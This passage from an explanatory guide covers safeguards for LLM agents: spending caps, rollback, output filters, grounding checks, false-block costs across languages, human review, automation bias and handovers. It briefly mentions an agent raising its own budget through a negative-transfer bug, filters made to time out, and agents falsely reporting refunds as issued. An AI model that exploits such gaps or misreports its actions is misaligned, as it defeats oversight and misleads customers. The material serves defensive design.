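A fraudster can get around a $200 cap on single payments made without staff approval by asking for five refunds of $190, so the airline also needs a cap per booking and per customer. A cap on the agent's total spending protects against faults that affect many conversations at once. With an average refund of $300, the invented airline's 5,000 monthly refunds come to about $2,100 an hour. If an update made the agent refund non-refundable tickets, an hourly cap of $6,000 would limit the loss until staff noticed. If a storm grounded the fleet, the same cap would delay refunds to thousands of people who are owed them, so staff must be able to raise it quickly.

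Caps also need testing. Concordat lets an agent transfer part of its budget to another agent. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own budget by transferring one.

A delay is useful only if someone can discover the mistake before the delay ends. When the agent cancels a trip, the airline could email every passenger on the booking without giving the reason. The Nguyen whose booking the agent cancelled by mistake would then have an hour to object while his seat was still available. But an hour is too long if the flight leaves in 40 minutes. The airline should also record the time of the customer's request as the cancellation time, so that the delay doesn't make her miss a refund deadline.

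When a change takes several steps, engineers can plan how to reverse each step. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system called SagaLLM, which prepares a compensating action for each step and runs these actions in reverse order if a later step fails. For example, if the refund tool rejected a payment, the agent would reinstate the trip it had cancelled. Checking that the refund will go through before cancelling anything is simpler still. The airline shouldn't assume that its agent software includes an undo function. *Always-On Agents*, a 2026 survey of agents with lasting memory, found that rollback was the rarest capability, and undoing outside effects such as payments was rarer still.

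### "But she said yes"

The airline's manager might argue that a customer is responsible for any loss from an action she approved. This is reasonable if, for example, the screen correctly stated that she would get nothing back, she chose "Cancel this flight", and she changed her mind a week later. The airline did what she asked, and if it had to compensate her, customers could reverse any decision at its expense.

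The argument fails if the information was wrong. In one of Wang and colleagues' recorded cases, a simulated customer wanted to cancel a trip only if it was refundable. The agent wrongly treated the booking as less than 24 hours old. The customer approved the cancellation believing it came with a full refund, but the agent cancelled the trip without one. Moffatt likewise chose to buy the tickets, but Air Canada still had to pay.

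Her approval also doesn't determine whether the airline's rules allow the refund. She doesn't administer those rules, and Wang and colleagues' system blocks a forbidden action whatever the customer says. If the agent offers her $380 by mistake and the airline reclaims it after she has spent it, her approval is a poor reason to make her bear the cost. She can't agree on behalf of everyone an action affects, either. For example, a companion who never saw the screen could lose his seat because she cancelled the whole booking.

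In tutoring, a confirmation step offers even less protection. A pupil who is asked whether he really wants to see the full solution will probably say yes and still lose the practice. In hiring, asking applicants to approve their own rejections is not a realistic safeguard.

If clicking yes always made the customer bear the loss, the airline could save money by adding confirmation buttons instead of deleting its withdrawn refund page. Under a fairer rule, the customer would bear the result of her choice only if the screen was accurate and complete, she could reasonably understand it, and the airline did exactly what the screen described. To apply this rule, the airline has to keep a copy of the screen she approved and a record of the tool call that followed.

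## Output filters and checks against source documents

Confirmation steps don't protect a customer who only asks a question, because a wrong answer can mislead her as soon as she reads it. An output filter checks the agent's text before she sees it. Most filters look for one kind of fault, so an airline can run several and still give a customer a false refund rule.

### Pattern rules, classifiers and grounding checks

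A pattern rule searches for text with a fixed shape, such as a 16-digit card number or an email address. It is fast and always gives the same result for the same text, but it doesn't identify whose data it has found. The refund agent may need to repeat a customer's own email address to her, so the software should compare each match with her record before masking it. A pattern rule also misses private facts that have no fixed shape, such as a passenger's medical reason for cancelling.

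A classifier is a model that scores text for a quality such as violence, usually after training on labelled examples. Microsoft's *Content filtering*, a 2024 guide to its cloud service, lists hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm as the main categories. A filter with these categories would pass "You can have your money back until the day before departure" even if the promise was false, because the sentence contains none of that content. The filter can't check the promise against the fare rules, so making it stricter would only block more harmless text.

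Other classifiers keep an agent on topic. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports tests of one on 2,000 messages per configuration. The first version wrongly approved 249 messages and wrongly blocked 37. A list of permitted requests cut the wrong approvals to 99, and further revision cut them to 47, without adding false blocks. Combining permitted and forbidden lists cut wrong approvals to 20 but raised false blocks to 82.

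A grounding check tests whether a source supports the reply. *GSAR* (2026) compares two common designs. HHEM is a classifier that gives a reply a single score, while RAGAS has an LLM split the reply into claims and judge each one. Splitting takes longer, but it shows which sentence is at fault. For the refund agent, it could work like this:

1. The agent drafts "Good news! You can cancel until the day before departure and get your $380 back. Shall I go ahead?"
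2. The checker ignores the greeting and the question, which leaves one claim about the deadline and another about the amount.
3. It looks up the deadline in the fare rules and the amount in the booking.
4. It marks each claim as supported, contradicted or not mentioned.
5. The software releases the reply only if the sources support both claims.

A reply can repeat words from the source and still make a claim the source doesn't support. The Amazon Web Services guide *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* gives the example of a bank whose documents list 23.99% as the charge for late credit card payments. A reply that calls 23.99% the transaction charge is ungrounded, even though the number appears in the documents.

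The checker's instructions also determine which errors it misses. *RankJudge* (2026) includes a prompt with an instruction for an LLM to skip negative claims unless the source directly contradicts them. Under that rule, "Your insurance does not cover this" would pass the check whenever the retrieved passages left out the list of covered reasons. An airline should require support from the source for refusals too, because customers rarely complain about false ones.

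| Draft reply | Pattern rule | Toxicity classifier | Grounding check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another passenger's phone number | Blocks it | Passes it | Passes it if the agent opened that passenger's record |
| A poem full of swearing | Passes it | Probably blocks it | May pass it, because it makes few factual claims |
| A refund rule the model invented | Passes it | Passes it | Should block it |
| A refund rule from a withdrawn page | Passes it | Passes it | Passes it if the checker uses the same page |

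### When the source is wrong

In the case that cost the invented customer $400, a checker using the withdrawn page as its source would find the reply fully supported. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* that their tests measure consistency with the source and assume the source is accurate. A product help page, *Context validation (grounding)*, advises operators to remove outdated entries from their knowledge base, but nobody at the airline had removed the withdrawn page.

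The airline can reduce its dependence on this by giving the checker a separate source, such as a small set of approved policies, each with an owner and an expiry date. The agent might then still rely on the withdrawn page, but the checker would not. This works only if someone keeps the set current, but that is much easier for a few pages of fare rules than for a whole document store.

The checker also needs the conversation and the tool log. One checker flagged an email address as invented because it was not in the legal documents, although the user had supplied it earlier in the chat. With the tool log, a checker could catch an agent that promises a refund and never issues it, by comparing "Your refund is on its way" with the payment tool's response.

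### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose 500 of the airline's 100,000 monthly replies contain a false rule, including the 100 from the withdrawn page. Suppose also that a filter catches 90% of those 500 replies and flags 2% of the rest. All of these figures are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False rule | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Sound reply | 1,990 | 97,510 | 99,500 |
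| All replies | 2,440 | 97,560 | 100,000 |

Only 450 of the 2,440 flags (about 18%) are correct, and 50 false replies still reach customers. The filter is fairly accurate, but sound replies outnumber false ones 199 to 1, so even a small error rate on sound replies produces most of the flags.

A larger share of the same filter's flags would be right if the agent made more errors. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), automatic judges checked 19,390 replies in simulated business conversations and found unsupported statements in 4.19% of those from a digital bank's support agent. At that rate, about 66% of the filter's flags would be right, but 419 false replies would get through. A field test in *K-FinHallu* (2026) suggests an even higher rate for a financial chatbot in Korea. Human assessors flagged 960 of 2,265 replies for various faults, and a closer look at some of these led to an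 estimate that 21.9% of all replies contained invented or unsupported content. The airline therefore has to measure its own agent's error rate before it can predict how many flags will be right.

### How well grounding checks work

The 90% and 2% in the example are optimistic for current grounding checks. Chen and colleagues tested detectors on natural errors that LLMs made when answering questions from documents. *HalluDetect* (Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues, 2025) used 115 conversations between legal experts and an Indian consumer-complaints chatbot.

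| Detector | Test | Errors caught | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge | Chen and colleagues | 82% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B, trained for the task | Chen and colleagues | 77% | 58% |
| HHEM 2.1 | Anaokar and colleagues | 98% | 28% |
| LettuceDetect | Anaokar and colleagues | 97% | 31% |
| HalluDetect with GPT-4o mini | Anaokar and colleagues | 94% | 54% |

About 35% of the answers in Chen and colleagues' test contained errors, so the Claude judge must have flagged roughly 29% of the error-free ones. At the airline, that rate would mean about 29,000 false flags a month, and only one flag in 70 would be correct. The real number of false flags would probably be much lower, because the researchers deliberately chose questions that an LLM was likely to get wrong, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, and fare rules are simpler than many of the documents in the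 test.

Detectors designed for single questions did badly on conversations. HHEM and LettuceDetect often flagged polite offers, suggestions and clarifying questions because no document supported them. HalluDetect avoids many of these errors by scoring each suspected fault for severity and dropping the minor ones. Its results may be inflated because the annotators started from its output when they labelled the conversations.

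AWS sells two versions of its check against source documents. The Classic version lowers a reply's score for conversational phrasing and reasonable inferences, while the Standard version allows for them. Classic is the default, and updating the settings later without specifying a version switches the check back to Classic.

Tests with planted errors can greatly overstate how well a detector works. The Mistral model caught 99% of errors that another LLM had written on request, with almost no false alarms, but only 77% of natural ones. Every detector also did worse on long documents. For the Claude judge, a score combining the share of errors caught with the share of flags that were correct fell from 0.71 on sources under 1,000 characters to 0.62 on those above 5,000. An airline would do better to give its checker the relevant paragraph than the whole policy, as long as that paragraph includes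 the exceptions. It should also test the checker on real replies labelled by several people, because individual annotators in Chen and colleagues' study were only about 77% accurate, even after training.

### Choosing the threshold

Many filters produce a score, and the operator decides which scores count as a flag. A stricter threshold catches more errors and blocks more sound replies. The airline might have these options (all invented):

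| Setting | False rules caught | Sound replies flagged | False rules that reach customers | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 98% | 10% | 10 | 9,950 |
| Medium | 90% | 2% | 50 | 1,990 |
| Lenient | 60% | 0.2% | 200 | 199 |

The best setting depends on the cost of each error. One in ten customers who read the false rule acts on it and loses $400, so each missed error costs $40 on average. The cost of a false block depends on what happens next. Suppose it is $0.10 for an automatic rewrite, $2 for a delay and an apology, or $10 for a conversation with a clerk. The monthly cost of missed errors and false blocks together would be:

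| Setting | $0.10 per false block | $2 per false block | $10 per false block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | $1,395 | $20,300 | $99,900 |
| Medium | $2,199 | $5,980 | $21,900 |
| Lenient | $8,020 | $8,398 | $9,990 |

The strict setting costs least when flagged replies are rewritten, the medium setting when they are replaced with an apology, and the lenient setting when they go to a clerk. Sending every reply flagged at the medium setting to a clerk would cost more than the $20,000 expected with no filter.

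If a missed error costs M and a false block costs B, a reply is worth flagging when the probability that it is false exceeds B / (B + M). When M is $40 and B is $2, this is 2/42, or about 5%. A filter's score is usually not a probability, so a threshold of 0.7 doesn't mean that the reply is 70% likely to be sound. The airline has to use its own labelled replies to measure how often replies with each score contain errors.

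AWS suggests a high threshold, meaning stricter filtering, for a customer-facing financial application. This makes sense if a wrong answer about a loan could cost someone thousands, but the calculation has to include the people whose correct answers are withheld by the filter, as well as losses the company doesn't pay. An airline that rejects every claim based on a false rule bears little of the $40 itself, so counting only its own losses, it would save money by switching the filter off.

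Changing the threshold won't help much if sound and false replies get similar scores. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) set detectors that partly rely on embeddings to catch 95% of errors. When the errors were artificial, the detectors flagged none of the sound replies, but on a set with natural errors they flagged 88% of the sound replies. This is plausible because a sentence and its negation can have similar embeddings.

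### Who bears the false blocks

Some companies filter customers' messages as well as the agent's replies, so a customer can lose service because of her wording. A traveller who asks whether she can check in a hunting rifle may be blocked because the word "rifle" also appears in threats. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) found that a classifier without special training flagged 85 of 238 legitimate questions about law and compliance, or 36%. Ordinary traffic causes far fewer false alarms. In its developers' tests on real, harmless text, *PGuard* (2026) blocked about 2.3% to 2.8% of replies and 3.7% to 5.1% of queries, depending on the version.

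Error rates also differ between languages. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open filters in eleven languages. They used hateful sentences without slurs or insults, and harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as replies that quote an insult to object to it. These are some of the results for two of the stronger filters:

| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless text flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless text flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
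|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% | 61% | 1% |
| German | 31% | 16% | 65% | 6% |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 69% | 16% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 20% | 77% | 57% | 40% |

Both filters raise the fewest false flags in Hindi because they flag less of everything in Hindi, including hateful sentences. They are barely better than chance at telling hateful Hindi sentences from harmless ones, so the low rate of false flags doesn't mean Hindi speakers are treated better. The harmless sentences were deliberately difficult, so a helpdesk would see far fewer false flags. The filters were built to check requests to an LLM, not to moderate hate speech. Two of the three researchers work for a company that builds safety systems.

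*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports a filter that missed 22.2% of harmful replies in Hindi and 4.6% in English. Across 17 languages, its false flags outnumbered its misses by 1,482 to 360, partly because only 16.6% of the replies were harmful. Its developers had used its failures on this test to create training data, so it may do worse elsewhere. In the multilingual tests in *SingGuard* (2026), Llama Guard 3, an older filter from Meta, was right about 95% of the time when it flagged a query, but it caught only 58% of harmful queries in one set and 29% in another. *BabelSafe* (2026) highlights low false-alarm rates only for filters that catch at least half of the harmful text, to avoid rewarding filters that flag almost nothing.

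Dialects can cause false blocks even in English. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive. In *How AI Fails* (2025), a toxicity model had a higher false-alarm rate for this dialect than for standard English at every threshold, so adjusting the threshold would not have made it fair. A customer who writes in this dialect could have an ordinary complaint blocked before it reaches the agent. Vocabulary can also cause false blocks. According to *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), lists of sexual words suppress harmless text by queer people and sex educators, and the verdicts of three guard models correlated with one such list. In a school, these filters could prevent a tutoring agent from explaining human reproduction.

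A low overall false-block rate can hide a much higher rate in one language. Suppose an airline's grounding check wrongly blocks 20% of its 1,900 sound replies in Vietnamese. Those 380 replies could be 19% of all false blocks, even though only 2% of conversations are in Vietnamese. The overall false-block rate could still be 2%. AWS's Classic check doesn't support Vietnamese, only English, French and Spanish.

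The airline should therefore measure both kinds of error in each language, with enough cases to distinguish real differences from chance. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if ten languages all have a true error rate of 10% and each is tested on 100 cases, the best and worst results will still differ by about nine percentage points on average. They estimate that reliably detecting a language with an error rate ten points higher than the others takes about 200 cases per language, and detecting a five-point difference takes about 800.

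### What happens after a flag

A rewrite is usually the quickest response. The checker sends the agent the failed claim and the passage that contradicts it, and the agent drafts a new reply. Anaokar and colleagues tested this with simulated customers, using their own detector to count errors. A chatbot whose drafts went through an LLM editor made 0.45 errors per turn, compared with 0.82 for the basic version, but 17 of its 30 conversations still contained at least one error, compared with 18 for the basic version. The software should therefore check the rewritten reply too, and stop after about two attempts.

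Rewriting can also damage a correct reply. If the checker wrongly flags "You are entitled to a full refund", the agent may replace it with advice to consult the website. The customer never sees the original, so she won't notice the false block, which may cost her far more than the $0.10 in the calculation above.

If rewriting fails, the software can withhold the reply and show a fixed message. A message that only says "I can't help with that" gives the customer no information or next step, so it should quote the current rule and offer a way to reach a person. The software must also track what the agent has already done. If the agent cancels a customer's flight and the filter then blocks the reply that reports it, the customer may still go to the airport. Any action that changes a booking therefore needs a separate notice, which the software writes from the booking record.

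Escalation is the safest response to a serious or unclear flag, but it uses staff time and has to work even when the filter stops the agent. On a Microsoft support forum, Elhanafy (2025) described an agent that was supposed to detect signs of self-harm and act on them. Even at the lowest blocking setting, runs sometimes ended before the agent could respond, and at other times the agent did not call a tool as instructed. This is one developer's experience, but a tutoring service could have the same problem if it relied on the agent to alert an adult.

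### Text that appears before the check

Chat services often stream replies, displaying the text while the model is still writing it. This makes the agent feel faster, but a filter may finish its check after the customer has read the text. By default, the software described in NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* shows each block of 200 tokens before checking it. Many refund answers are shorter than that, so a customer could read an entire false rule before the check began. Another setting checks each block before showing it, which adds a delay.

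By default, Microsoft and AWS check text before displaying it, but both offer a faster mode that displays text before the check finishes. In Microsoft's faster mode, a warning may arrive up to about 1,000 characters late. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* warns that its faster mode can't mask personal data.

Some researchers have tried to shorten the delay caused by filtering. *SentGuard* (2026) checks a reply sentence by sentence while the model writes the next one, and the user sees only sentences that have passed. The monitor in *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) detects harmful content about as well as filters that read the whole reply, but needs only the first 18% on average. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) estimates from the start of a reply whether the rest is likely to become harmful.

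These methods suit violent or hateful text, which often reveals its subject early. A refund reply may be correct until its last sentence, or it can start with a rule that seems false until the next sentence limits it to flexible tickets. The airline should hold any reply about money or entitlements until the checker has read all of it. The wait will probably be a few seconds in a chat. It is harder to justify on the telephone, because callers already face long silences, but the agent can say that it is checking the fare rules.

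### When the filter is down

A filter can crash or take too long. According to Microsoft's 2024 guide, the reply then goes out unfiltered, with an error marker that the operator's software can detect. Engineers call this failing open. Akka's *Streaming and flow control*, a software supplier's guide, recommends that the service not send the text if a required filter fails, which engineers call failing closed.

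Failing open may do less harm during a short outage. In two hours the airline sends about 280 replies, of which one or two contain a false rule. Failing closed would leave about 280 customers waiting or send them to staff. Once the filter works again, the airline can run the stored replies through it and correct any false ones the same day.

Akka argues for failing closed because a filter that fails open will stop working under heavy load, when it matters most. A storm that grounds the fleet could overload the filter while thousands of people are asking about refunds. An attacker might also try to make the filter time out. A later correction can't undo the disclosure of another passenger's itinerary.

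The airline can set a different rule for each filter. If the personal data filter fails, the agent should send no free text, and the software should offer customers fixed messages and a transfer to staff. If the grounding check fails, the agent could still report flight times directly from the booking system, but the software should answer refund questions by quoting the current policy. Either failure should alert an engineer immediately. If nobody notices the error marker for a month, all 500 false replies will reach customers instead of 50.

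## Human review and escalation

A flagged reply or a large refund can wait for a person's decision. A person can also check the agent's work later, or take over while the customer is still in the chat. The timing largely determines which failures human review can catch:

| Kind of review | Example | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before effect | A clerk approves every refund above $200 | A payment on a forged certificate, before the money leaves | Cases that no rule sends to the clerk, such as a false refusal |
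| Sample afterwards | A supervisor reads 200 random chats a month | Common errors that nobody has reported | Rare errors, and harm that is already done |
| On appeal | A rejected applicant asks a recruiter to look again | An error that the affected person has noticed | Silent failures |
| Live escalation | The agent passes the chat to a clerk | An urgent or unusual case, while there is still time to help | Cases that show no sign of trouble |

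Random sampling is the only one of these methods that works without anyone first suspecting a problem, so it is the best way to find silent failures. But it would not help the man who writes to the refund agent with chest pain. The agent misses an emergency like his about once in 200,000 conversations, so a sample would almost certainly not include his, and only live escalation would be fast enough to help him.

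An appeal depends on what the affected person knows, so it is little use to the nurse with the misread CV unless the hospital explains her result.

### "A human checks it, so it is safe"

The hospital might defend its hiring agent by pointing out that a recruiter checks the agent's decisions. This protects an applicant from the agent's mistake only if:

1. the recruiter sees the case
2. she has the evidence that would reveal the mistake
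3. she has time to examine it
4. she judges independently of the agent
5. she can change the result.

A review can fail at any of these points. If each of the five conditions held independently for 90% of the agent's mistakes, the recruiter would correct only about 59% of them (0.9^5).

### Seeing the case and the evidence

In a 2024 survey cited in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), only 21% of companies said they rejected applicants without human review. But a recruiter who reviews only the agent's shortlist never sees the applicants it rejected. The hospital's agent advances 320 of 2,000 applicants, so reading those 320 CVs carefully would not help the 84 people it wrongly rejected.

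*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) describes a similar limit at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Its software recommends 100 candidates for each vacancy from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters can also search the database themselves, but they view an average of only about 106 CVs per job.

Even a recruiter who opens the nurse's case may miss the mistake. If the screen shows only "two years of experience" and the agent's score, the rejection looks correct, so she needs to see the original CV. Likewise, a clerk who checks a reply about refunds needs the current fare rules and the customer's booking.

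Some information is better withheld from human reviewers. Jobindex, for example, hides candidates' names, photographs, birth dates and gender from its recruiters because these details could influence a decision without helping them judge whether someone can do the job.

### How much time review takes

At the medium setting, the airline's output filter flags 2,440 replies a month. If a clerk takes three minutes to check each one, that is 122 hours of work, most of a full-time job. Only 450 of the flagged replies are false, so the clerk works about 16 minutes for each false reply found. Checking all 100,000 replies at the same speed would take 5,000 hours a month, or more than 30 clerks.

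The monthly total understates the problem because customers wait for these replies at all hours. On average, 3.4 flags arrive each hour, which is about ten minutes of work. To deal with them promptly, the airline needs someone available for all 720 hours of the month. Staff who already answer chats are a sensible choice for the job, as long as they can interrupt what they are doing.

Suppose a storm then increases the number of flags tenfold. One clerk would get 102 minutes of work each hour, and after six hours about 84 customers would be waiting. She could catch up by spending one minute on each flag instead of three. The log would still record that a person had reviewed every case, but she might have time only to read the reply and not to look up the rule.

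Checking an agent's messages may not save much time over writing them. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* describes a small simulation run after the LearnLM trial. Six tutors taught while six others played pupils and opened a new conversation every minute. Tutors working alone could handle 2.3 conversations at once, and those supervising LearnLM could handle 3.5. But supervised conversations took 5.1 minutes instead of 3.9, so supervising tutors completed only about 16% more of them per hour.

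Each run ended when a tutor pressed a help button or a pupil saw no activity for more than a minute. The simulation therefore measured how many conversations tutors could keep going, not how many errors they missed near that limit. A school that sets tutors' workload from these figures could leave them too busy to check properly.

### Whether people judge independently of the agent

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice without checking it enough. Wilson and colleagues tested whether people would correct racially biased advice about CVs. Their usable data covered 1,526 rounds of screening by 528 US residents recruited online.

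In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five male candidates for interview. Four candidates were qualified. Two of them were White, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. Names and memberships of student or ethnic associations signalled race. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, and the researchers excluded rounds in which a participant chose him. Every valid choice therefore included two candidates from one racial group and one from the other.

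Participants first chose without any advice. In three later rounds, they saw simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or completely one-sided. The researchers based the moderate bias on tests of real language models, and also reversed it for some participants. These are the estimated shares of choices in which White candidates were the majority:

| Recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
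|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Usually favour White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Always favour White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Usually favour the other candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Always favour the other candidates | 9% | 14% |

When the advice was moderately biased, participants' choices closely matched it, with no statistically significant difference. They resisted slightly when the advice was completely one-sided, but still followed it in about 85% to 90% of cases.

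Distrusting the AI did not reliably protect participants from its bias. One-sided advice in favour of non-White candidates for high-status jobs still strongly influenced participants who called the recommendations poor. Those who said the advice was unimportant mostly ignored one-sided advice that fitted common stereotypes, but followed it when it contradicted those stereotypes. They may have recognised only the familiar kind of bias.

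Taking an implicit association test before screening the CVs seemed to make participants' choices less stereotypical, with shifts of about 13%. The test is a timed sorting task that measures how readily people associate racial groups with high or low status. The evidence for this effect is weak, because the overall pattern was statistically significant but none of the individual comparisons was. Participants' scores on the test didn't predict their choices, so being reminded of stereotypes may have mattered more than having few of them.

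The experiment probably overstates how readily a recruiter would follow bad advice. The four main candidates were about equally qualified, so a participant had no strong reason to disagree with the AI and could sensibly use it to break a tie. The results don't show that people would follow the AI if it recommended a clearly worse candidate. Most participants were not professional recruiters, and no one's job depended on their choices. But close decisions between qualified people are common in hiring, and a small bias in each could exclude many applicants from one group.

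### Evidence from professionals

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two job or loan applicants 12 times, and earned more if a chosen applicant performed well on a task. Some decided without AI, some had an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some had one that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

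The researchers warned participants that relying on the biased AI could lead them to discriminate, and showed them how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade. Participants were still as likely to follow the biased AI as the fair one.

The AI may have influenced participants less than in Wilson and colleagues' experiment. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in an early abstract that participants followed the AI in 55% of cases. If this figure counts every pair, it is only slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

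Human recruiters can be unfair even when they are completely independent of the agent. Before seeing any applicants, 60% of the professionals said they preferred Germans, and people in each country tended to prefer their compatriots. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, partly because people could override its advice to suit their preferences. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) also found several cognitive biases in human recruiters' assessments.

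Kaya and Bogers found more encouraging results at Jobindex, using records from 58,765 vacancies between April 2023 and July 2025. They divided the rate at which recruiters contacted women in the database by the rate for men, so 1 means equal rates. For comparison, they calculated what would have happened if Jobindex had automatically contacted the AI's top recommendations.

| How Jobindex chose candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
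|---|---|
| AI's top recommendations, with no human check | 0.70 |
| Recruiter selects from the AI's list | 0.79 |
| Recruiter skips the list and searches alone | 0.81 |
| Recruiter searches after checking the list | 0.88 |

When recruiters used the list, the candidates they selected from it and from their own searches had a combined ratio of 0.85. Human review made the outcome more equal, though men still had an advantage. Because names and photographs were hidden, the recruiters probably weren't deliberately correcting for gender. They may have judged suitability better than the model, which could have learned from decisions made when recruiters still saw names and photographs.

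Checking the list may not have caused the improvement over searching alone. Recruiters chose which vacancies to use it for, often based on the industry or how difficult the job seemed, so the two sets of vacancies differ. The ratio also compares recruiters' choices with all available CVs, including those of people unsuited to the job. Kaya works for Jobindex. The software matches CVs to vacancies and isn't an LLM agent that rejects applicants.

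The two results may be compatible. Wilson and colleagues' participants saw candidates' race and little else that distinguished them, while the Danish recruiters saw real differences in experience and could look for other candidates themselves. This suggests having the hospital's recruiter read a CV and record her own decision before she sees the agent's score. This would take longer than approving a recommendation, but she could not copy the agent.

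Improving the agent may make independent judgement harder. Kaya and Bogers describe research by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did better with a lower-quality AI and, when given a higher-quality one, did worse than inexperienced recruiters. A reviewer who has agreed with an agent 500 times may have stopped checking for mistakes.

### What a high approval rate can't prove

In the LearnLM trial, tutors approved 74.4% of the model's 3,617 drafts unchanged. The published rate of 76.4% also includes drafts with edits of one or two characters, most of which removed or changed an emoji. But one of these edits corrected a mathematical error, changing the highest common factor of 6 and 9 from 2 to 3. The size of an edit is therefore a poor measure of how serious the mistake was.

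The tutors were qualified teachers, and their instructions were to revise each draft until they were happy to send it themselves. The edits show that many did more than click "approve":

| Main reason for the edit | Share of edits |
|---|---|
| Pace, for example letting a pupil move on once he had the answer | 44.3% |
| Factual or contextual clarity | 33.6% |
| Tone or personality | 19.5% |

Most of these changes would be hard to automate. A fact-checking filter, for example, would pass a correct question that a frustrated pupil doesn't want to answer.

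The approval rate doesn't show whether the approved drafts were good, because tutors who had stopped reading carefully would also have approved most drafts. The later audit left out the approved drafts, so it doesn't show whether they were good either.

To find out how often tutors miss errors, a second tutor could reread a random sample of approved drafts without knowing what the first had decided. The operator could also insert drafts with known errors, making sure that they never reach a pupil. If tutors approved ten of 50 such drafts, the operator could estimate that they miss roughly one error in five.

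### The power to change the result

LearnLM's tutors could change any draft, but employees elsewhere may feel less free to disagree. In interviews and workshops after their experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues found that professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair. The professionals also asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI.

The hospital could give its recruiters a written rule, for example that they can advance anyone whose CV shows a qualification the agent missed and don't need to ask a manager first. It should also avoid judging them by how many applications they process in an hour. Agreeing with the agent takes one click, while disagreeing may require a written explanation, so a speed target discourages recruiters from correcting the agent's mistakes.

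Human approval also has to withstand deliberate attacks, and Microsoft's 2026 red-team review found it to be the control most often defeated.

### Choosing which cases a person sees

If staff can't check everything, the company needs a rule for choosing which cases to review. Routing by confidence sends a person the cases with the lowest confidence scores. Some systems calculate confidence from the model's token probabilities, and others prompt the model for a percentage. The LLM generates that percentage as text, just as it generates the answer, and answers labelled "95% certain" may not be right 95% of the time.

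The hospital can test this by comparing the agent's stated confidence with recruiters' later judgements. Suppose the agent gives one of two confidence levels for each of its 1,680 rejections, and recruiters review enough of them to estimate the real errors (all figures invented):

| Stated confidence | Rejections | Errors if the percentage were accurate | Estimated real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
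| 99% | 1,000 | 10 | 40 |
| 90% | 680 | 68 | 44 |
| All | 1,680 | 78 | 84 |

The agent makes four times as many errors as it should in the cases it is most confident about, although the totals are close enough that it looks well calibrated overall. If recruiters reviewed only the rejections marked 90%, they would never see 40 of the 84 people who should have advanced.

An agent's confidence is especially unhelpful when the error comes from its input. If the parser misreads a CV and reports only two years of experience, the LLM can be confident, and correct, that two years is too few. The withdrawn refund page states its rule clearly, so an agent that repeats the rule has no reason to express doubt. Adjusting the LLM's confidence percentages to match past results would not help the hospital identify which CVs the parser had misread.

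Routing by severity depends instead on what could happen if the agent is wrong. For example, a person approves a large refund even if the agent's confidence score is 99%, and any message that mentions chest pain goes to a person immediately. Fixed rules in ordinary code are useful because they still work when the LLM misclassifies a serious case as routine. The rules will miss unusual wording, so a separate classifier could look for cases they don't cover.

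Severity rules can take more staff time than the filter does. If 3,000 of the airline's 5,000 monthly refunds are above $200, approving them at three minutes each takes 150 hours. If only 600 are above $500, raising the limit to $500 would cut the time to 30 hours, but the airline could then lose up to $500 instead of $200 on a mistaken refund that no one checks.

It could combine both methods like this:

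| | Minor consequences | Serious consequences |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | The agent acts, and staff check a random sample later | A person approves the action first |
| Low confidence | The agent asks a question or passes the case to the normal queue | A person takes over immediately |

The airline needs the random sample even if few of its cases contain errors. Without it, the airline could not tell whether high confidence still meant high accuracy after its supplier changed the model.

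### What a handover must carry

When an agent escalates a conversation, the person who takes over has to know enough to continue it. For the refund agent, a handover should include:

- who the customer is, and whether the agent has verified this
- what she wants, in her own words
- the full conversation and any documents she sent
- what the agent has promised her
- each action it attempted, and whether the tool confirmed it
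- the rule or passage it relied on
- why it is handing over, and what a person has to decide
- any deadline, such as her flight's departure time
- the language she uses and any help she needs to communicate.

Suppose a customer has spent 20 minutes explaining to an LLM agent that her insurance covers her cancellation. The agent hands her over to a clerk, who receives only the booking number and asks her to start again. Although the handover technically worked, she gives up and may lose her refund.

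An agent's summary can save the clerk time, but it can also contain the agent's own mistake. For example, "Customer wants a refund on a non-refundable ticket" leaves out that the agent had promised the customer a refund ten minutes earlier. The clerk is then likely to refuse the refund, for the same reason that Wilson and colleagues' participants followed the recommendations in front of them. The clerk should be able to open the original conversation, and the software should fill in the list of completed actions from the tool log.

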